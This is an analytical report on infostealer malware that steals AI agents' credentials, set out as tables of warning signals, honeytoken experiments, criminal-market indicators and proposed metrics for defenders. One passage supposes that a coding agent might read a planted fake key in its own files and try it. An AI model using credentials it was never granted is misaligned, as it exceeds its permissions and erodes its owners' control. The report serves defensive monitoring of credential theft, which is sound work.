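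Bitsight's count of posts on 16 forums gives a rough idea of where interest is heading. Mentions of AI agents, of hidden instructions meant to mislead them, and of the Model Context Protocol rose by 67% from February to August 2026. AI discussion as a whole rose by 45%, so mentions of these topics grew only about 15% relative to it (1.67 / 1.45 = 1.15). Many of those posts must also have been about using agents to commit crimes rather than stealing from them.

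*Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, is the closest thing to a forecast from a public body. It says that the security industry's warning about dedicated modules "indicates a credible risk of further incidents", but it adds no evidence of its own, and an AI system wrote at least part of it. No police force or cybersecurity agency seems to have published a dated forecast for agent credentials, and nobody seems to have published one for the price of controlling an agent.

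## Which signals would show defenders that it is happening?

The earliest public sign that thieves want agent credentials is a new rule in an infostealer for collecting them. The clearest sign of a market is several sellers offering them at posted prices. By December 2026, at least eleven infostealers had such rules, but no public report described such a market. Thieves were clearly misusing AI accounts and cloud keys, but nobody seems to have published a test of how often they steal and use the secrets that agents store.

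In the table, "harm" means that someone uses the stolen secret, since the theft alone may never affect the owner. A honeytoken is a fake credential that defenders plant to raise an alarm when someone uses it.

| Signal | Milestone it marks | Who sees it first | Before or after harm | Likely false alarm | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware: a rule for an agent product | Dedicated collection; standard collection once most leading families have one | Malware researchers | Before, for most victims | A general file sweep, or a rule in malware that few criminals use | At least eleven infostealers; one leading family if Remus counts as Lumma |
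| Malware: a labelled section for agents in logs | Separate sale is getting closer | Log buyers and log-monitoring firms | Often before | A label inside the malware that customers never see | No public case |
| Market: a search filter for agents | Separate sale | Customers of the shop | Often before | A search box that accepts any word | No public case |
| Market: validity checks | Separate sale is getting closer | Buyers and forum researchers | Often before | Software that checks ordinary AI accounts | On offer for AI sessions; no public case for agents |
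| Market: replacement guarantees | Commoditization | Buyers | Often before | A promise that the seller never keeps | No public case for agents |
| Market: posted prices | Separate sale | Buyers and forum researchers | Often before | Cheap access that comes from free credit, not theft | For AI access only |
| Market: several competing sellers | Commoditization | Forum researchers | Often before | One seller using several names | For AI access only |
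| Use: a honeytoken alarm | First theft, if nobody has reported one before | The owner of the token | At the first misuse | The owner's staff, security software or agent | Frequent on public servers; no published test among an agent's secrets |
| Use: one session on two devices | First theft, if nobody has reported one before | The provider | During | A traveller or a VPN user | No public counts |
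| Use: an unexplained model bill | None; it shows demand for access | The provider or the account owner | After | The owner's own agent stuck in a loop | Single losses of $25,000 to nearly $1 million |
| Use: forced logouts by a provider | None; it shows theft on a larger scale | The provider, then its users | After for some users, before for others | A precaution or a technical fault | Anthropic ended stolen Claude sessions in August 2026 |
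| Control channel: repeated listings of live agents | Separate sale | Forum researchers | After the break-in, perhaps before further harm | One seller repeating an offer, or a computer that happens to have an agent | One listing, for a whole computer |
| Control channel: falling asking prices | Commoditization | Forum researchers | The same | Worse goods, or a seller nobody trusts | Unknown, with only one public price |

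### What would change in the malware?

Infostealers that target AI tools were still appearing in autumn 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Даркнет внедряет умный HR*, reports that in September BI.ZONE found two newly advertised infostealers that use a language model to profile their victims. Malware of this kind also steals chat histories and login data from AI assistants. One of the two products, Bee Stealer, costs $300. But part of this description comes from the developers' advertising, and BI.ZONE had seen only isolated cases of the profiling in use.

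Other newcomers don't seem to have such rules. The Hacker News lists what VOLTA takes, including cloud keys, Microsoft login tokens and an estimate of the value of the victim's Roblox account, but doesn't mention any AI agent. This is weak evidence against the trend, because a published list can be incomplete and developers can add a rule later.

A labelled section in the logs would be better evidence of demand than a rule, because it exists to help customers find the goods. Kynx comes close to having one. Expert Insights reports that the malware has a named module for AI coding tools, but its logs have no matching category.

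### What would change in the shops?

Markovic reports that buyers at the shop with AI-written profiles can filter by location, internet provider, malware family, operating system, date, price and seller, and can search separately for domains, email addresses, cookies and files. There is no filter for AI agents, but buyers can also describe what they want in plain language. The shop could therefore serve people looking for agent credentials without adding anything that researchers would notice. Advance orders, like those on Russian Market, are hard to see for the same reason.

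A replacement guarantee would be a stronger signal than a price, because honouring it uses up the seller's stock. If only one token in four still works, a seller who replaces the dead ones uses up four tokens on average for each satisfied customer. Only a seller with a large supply or a good validity check can keep that up. Rippers can promise replacements too, so the guarantee means little until customers confirm that the seller honours it.

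Complaints can be more informative than listings, because a customer who complains about dead or duplicate credentials has probably paid for them. SC Media describes forum posts in which many customers make such complaints. Similar complaints about agent credentials would be some of the first evidence of real sales.

### How soon do thieves try an exposed key?

Thieves sometimes take only seconds to try a key left on a public server, according to several experiments with honeytokens, which are fake keys that trigger an alarm when used. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that thieves tried most of the Amazon keys they harvested less than 90 seconds after harvesting them. CyberDesserts put six fake keys on a server that looked like AI infrastructure and left it online for five days in May 2026. The server recorded when a machine read a key, and another company's alarm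 system recorded when someone tried to use it.

The delay was between 30 and 105 seconds in six cases and 37 minutes in a seventh. "Most" therefore means that four of the seven delays were under 90 seconds. Even if the cases were independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 84%.

The cases aren't independent, because only two of the six keys ever raised an alarm. Several machines must have read the same key, and CyberDesserts matched each attempt to a reading mostly by timing, which could make the delays look too short. For example, an alarm 30 seconds after one thief read a key might have come from another thief who had read it hours earlier. In the most reliable case, the same machine read a key and tried it 74 seconds later.

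The experiment also gives some evidence that stolen keys circulate. Some of the machines that tried the keys had never contacted the server, and one attempt came at least 17 hours after the server had gone offline. CyberDesserts couldn't tell whether someone had sold the keys or the same people had used other machines.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a later test in which decoy servers handed out fake Amazon credentials and thieves tried to run AI models with them. On August 29, 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and tried to run Amazon's cheapest language model within ten seconds. On September 3, a different machine tried the same model ten seconds after it got a credential, although only the alarm system has a record of that theft. Thieves took 52 sets in total. The post reports 25 refused calls to Amazon, but the bursts it describes add up to more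 than 50, so its totals are less reliable than its timing.

The machines behind these attempts also searched for the stored keys of several AI coding tools, so whoever ran them wanted agent credentials. But they were scanning public servers, not infecting computers, so this doesn't count as dedicated collection. The attempts to run a model also don't prove that a resale market exists. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief may have been testing the credential before selling it, looking for free computing, or finding out what else it gave access to.

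Earlier tests mostly put keys on public websites, and their results varied widely. Clutch Security ran a test on more than a dozen sites (Help Net Security, *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation*, 2024). Cybenari also ran a test (ThreatDown, *Gone in 60 seconds*), as did Entro Labs (Cyber Security News, *Hackers Hijacking Access to Cloud-based AI Models With Exposed Keys*). Bourke and Grzelak put new Amazon keys on little-known hosting sites every half hour for about a week (*Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, 2018).

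| Test | Where the keys were | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Bourke and Grzelak, 2018 | Little-known hosting sites | Nobody used some of them while they were valid |
| Clutch, 2024 | GitHub, Docker Hub | Minutes |
| Clutch, 2024 | PyPI, Pastebin, Postman Community | Hours |
| Clutch, 2024 | GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow and others | 1 to 5 days |
| Clutch, 2024 | npm, private GitHub snippets | Never |
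| Cybenari | npm, PyPI, GitHub | 60, 119 and 127 seconds |
| Entro Labs | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | Under 19 minutes, to reach AI models |
| CyberDesserts, May 2026 | Its own server | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in one |
| hrbrmstr, August–September 2026 | Decoy servers | Ten seconds, twice |

Clutch and Cybenari got opposite results for npm. Thieves may have started watching npm between the two tests, or one of the results may be chance. The time to first use also reflects only the fastest of perhaps dozens of thieves who read the same key. None of these reports describes planting a key from OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI company, so how soon thieves use such keys is unknown, even on public servers.

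### Why is public exposure different from infostealer theft?

The delays in the table don't show how soon thieves use what infostealers steal. Anyone can read a key on a public server, so the first thief to use it has an advantage over the others. A key stolen by an infostealer goes to one operator, who may sort the log, take the wallets and sell the rest before anyone tries the key.

In *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016) compared Gmail accounts whose passwords had been leaked in three ways. They filled 100 accounts with old business emails, then posted the passwords for 50 on text-sharing sites and 30 on criminal forums. They let infostealers take the other 20 by logging in on computers they had deliberately infected. They then recorded visits to the accounts for seven months.

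| How the passwords leaked | Accounts | Share of all visits that came within 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text-sharing sites | 50 | 80% |
| Criminal forums | 30 | 60% |
| Infostealers | 20 | 40% |

Visits to the email accounts stolen by infostealers jumped about 30 days after the theft and again after 100 days. Earlier visitors had only checked that the login worked, but visitors during these jumps searched the mailboxes for valuable information. Onaolapo and colleagues suspected that the original thieves had sold the accounts, though the thieves may have returned themselves.

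These delays are probably shorter in 2026. The experiment took place in 2015, before log shops became common, and used 20 accounts and two malware families. Google also turned off login checks that would have blocked most of the visits. Microsoft has since reported company break-ins within two or three days of an infostealer theft. But the basic difference should remain, and it matters for agents because many of their tokens would expire within a few days.

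Counts of exposed secrets also don't measure how much infostealers take. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117, or 9%, still worked. Leaks of AI-service secrets rose by 81% in 2025. The owners published these secrets by mistake, so the counts measure how much thieves could pick up for free.

### What would an alarm from an agent's files prove?

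Suppose a firm has a coding agent on 200 laptops and plants a different fake cloud key among the agent's stored secrets on each one. Someone at an unfamiliar address then tries the key planted on a sales department laptop, which triggers an alarm.

The alarm proves that someone or something obtained that key and tried it. Because each laptop has its own key, the firm also knows which computer or backup the key came from. A thief often starts by checking what the key can do, so the firm may have time to cancel the agent's real credentials before anyone uses them. But CyberDesserts notes that Amazon's own activity log typically takes 5 to 15 minutes to record a call, so an alarm that relies on this log may arrive after the thief has finished checking.

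The alarm doesn't prove that an infostealer took the key. An employee may have tried it out of curiosity, or security software may have tested it. The agent itself may also have tried it, since it can read its own files and might use a key that looks useful. These explanations are less likely, but still possible, if the key was used from an unfamiliar address.

Even if an infostealer took the agent's fake key, it may have picked it up by accident in a general file sweep. The firm could test this by planting a second fake key in an unrelated file. If thieves tried only the agent's key at one firm, that could be chance, but the same result at dozens of firms would be good evidence that they were targeting agents. An alarm also doesn't prove that the key was sold. Attempts from unconnected networks weeks apart would make resale more likely, but one thief can use several networks.

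Silence is weak evidence of safety. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft in a given year, and half of all thieves would try the fake key, then after a year without an alarm the chance that a theft occurred is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) = 5.3%

The year without alerts has only cut the estimate roughly in half. Bourke and Grzelak say that thieves who know a firm uses honeytokens may also leave its real credentials alone. That would be good for the firm, but it would make a lack of alerts even harder to interpret.

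### What would show that live agents are for sale?

A single listing is weak evidence, and the only one so far, for $25,000, was for a whole computer. Several offers from sellers with a record of completed deals would mark a real change, especially if the agent were the main product. Falling prices would then suggest that supply was growing, provided the prices compared were for similar agents. A $25,000 listing for an executive's assistant followed by a $50 listing for a hobbyist's would not show that prices had fallen.

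Attacks on the systems around agents are the most likely false alarm, because reports of them could multiply without anyone selling control of an agent. The intruders that Microsoft investigated wanted credentials and computing power, and the fake MCP servers that The Hacker News describes were used to lure victims of ordinary theft.

### Who can see the signals that the public can't?

Only the provider can compare how one session behaves across devices, and it can look for the same pattern in thousands of accounts. In the warning email that Malwarebytes reproduces, Anthropic told users that "our systems detected this activity on your account". A user would have seen only that their usage allowance was running down without them using it. Providers can also find out which stolen sessions thieves used, which counting logs can't show. Kirk recommends that companies also monitor their own sessions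 for reuse, but they can do this only for services that share the necessary data.

Log-monitoring firms can sometimes detect a theft before anyone misuses the stolen data. SpyCloud says that in one year it recovered 8.6 billion session cookies stolen by infostealers and phishing from criminal sources. When it finds a customer's login page in an infostealer log, it can alert the login provider Okta, which then ends the affected user's sessions. SpyCloud says this takes seconds once it finds the log, but the thief may have had the log for days by then.

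Hudson Rock makes the stronger claim in InfoStealers that, in many company breaches, it had seen the stolen credentials years before the attack. Both firms sell this kind of warning, so they have an interest in making it sound valuable. But the Snowflake thieves did use at least one login that was more than three years old.

Outside researchers depend on monitoring companies for data. *Tracking What Works* (2026) studied how victims became infected, using 53,896 anonymized logs from the summer of 2025 obtained through one such company, Flare. Each log came with a list of files on the victim's computer. Data like these could also show how many victims had an agent installed, but nobody seems to have published that count.

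### Which public figures would make the trend measurable?

A monthly series showing the share of infostealer logs that contain agent credentials would be more useful to defenders than announcements of new malware. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* publishes a similar series for logins to the services that companies use to manage their employees' access. Flare found such logins in 2.05 million of the 18.7 million logs it searched from January to November 2025. The monthly share rose from about 6% in January 2024 to nearly 14% in November 2025.

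Flare's report also illustrates two problems that such a series would have to avoid. Flare reports that the number of logs fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025, but its 2025 data stop in November. If the 2024 figure covers all twelve months, the monthly rate fell by only about 14%. Flare also acknowledges that the growing share may only reflect the spread of these login services among companies. A rising share of logs with agent credentials could likewise mean only that more people use agents.

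Dividing by the number of victims who have the agent would solve this second problem:

collection rate = logs with the agent's credentials / logs from computers with the agent installed

Suppose 10% of infected computers have an agent and 2% of logs contain its credentials, so the collection rate is 20%. A year later, 8% of logs contain them. If the agent is still on 10% of infected computers, the rate has risen to 80% and infostealers have become much better at taking its credentials. If the agent has spread to 40% of infected computers, the rate is still 20% and more logs contain the credentials only because more computers have the agent.

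Four regular figures would cover most of the milestones:

| Figure | Who could publish it | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly collection rate for each major agent, by malware family | Log-monitoring firms | Standard collection, including by general file sweeps |
| Leading families with a default rule for agents, with the date of the last check | Malware researchers | Dedicated and standard collection |
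| Number of sellers, typical price and confirmed sales of agent credentials and live agents | Firms that watch criminal markets | Separate sale and commoditization |
| Stolen sessions and keys cancelled each month, and how many thieves had used | AI providers | Actual misuse |

Security companies already publish large numbers, but they measure other things. For example, Gen Digital detected infostealers on the computers of more than 3.3 million users in the first half of 2026, but that count doesn't show how many of those users had an agent. Providers have the best data on misuse but may be reluctant to publish figures that make their products look unsafe. Combined totals for several providers would avoid singling out any one.
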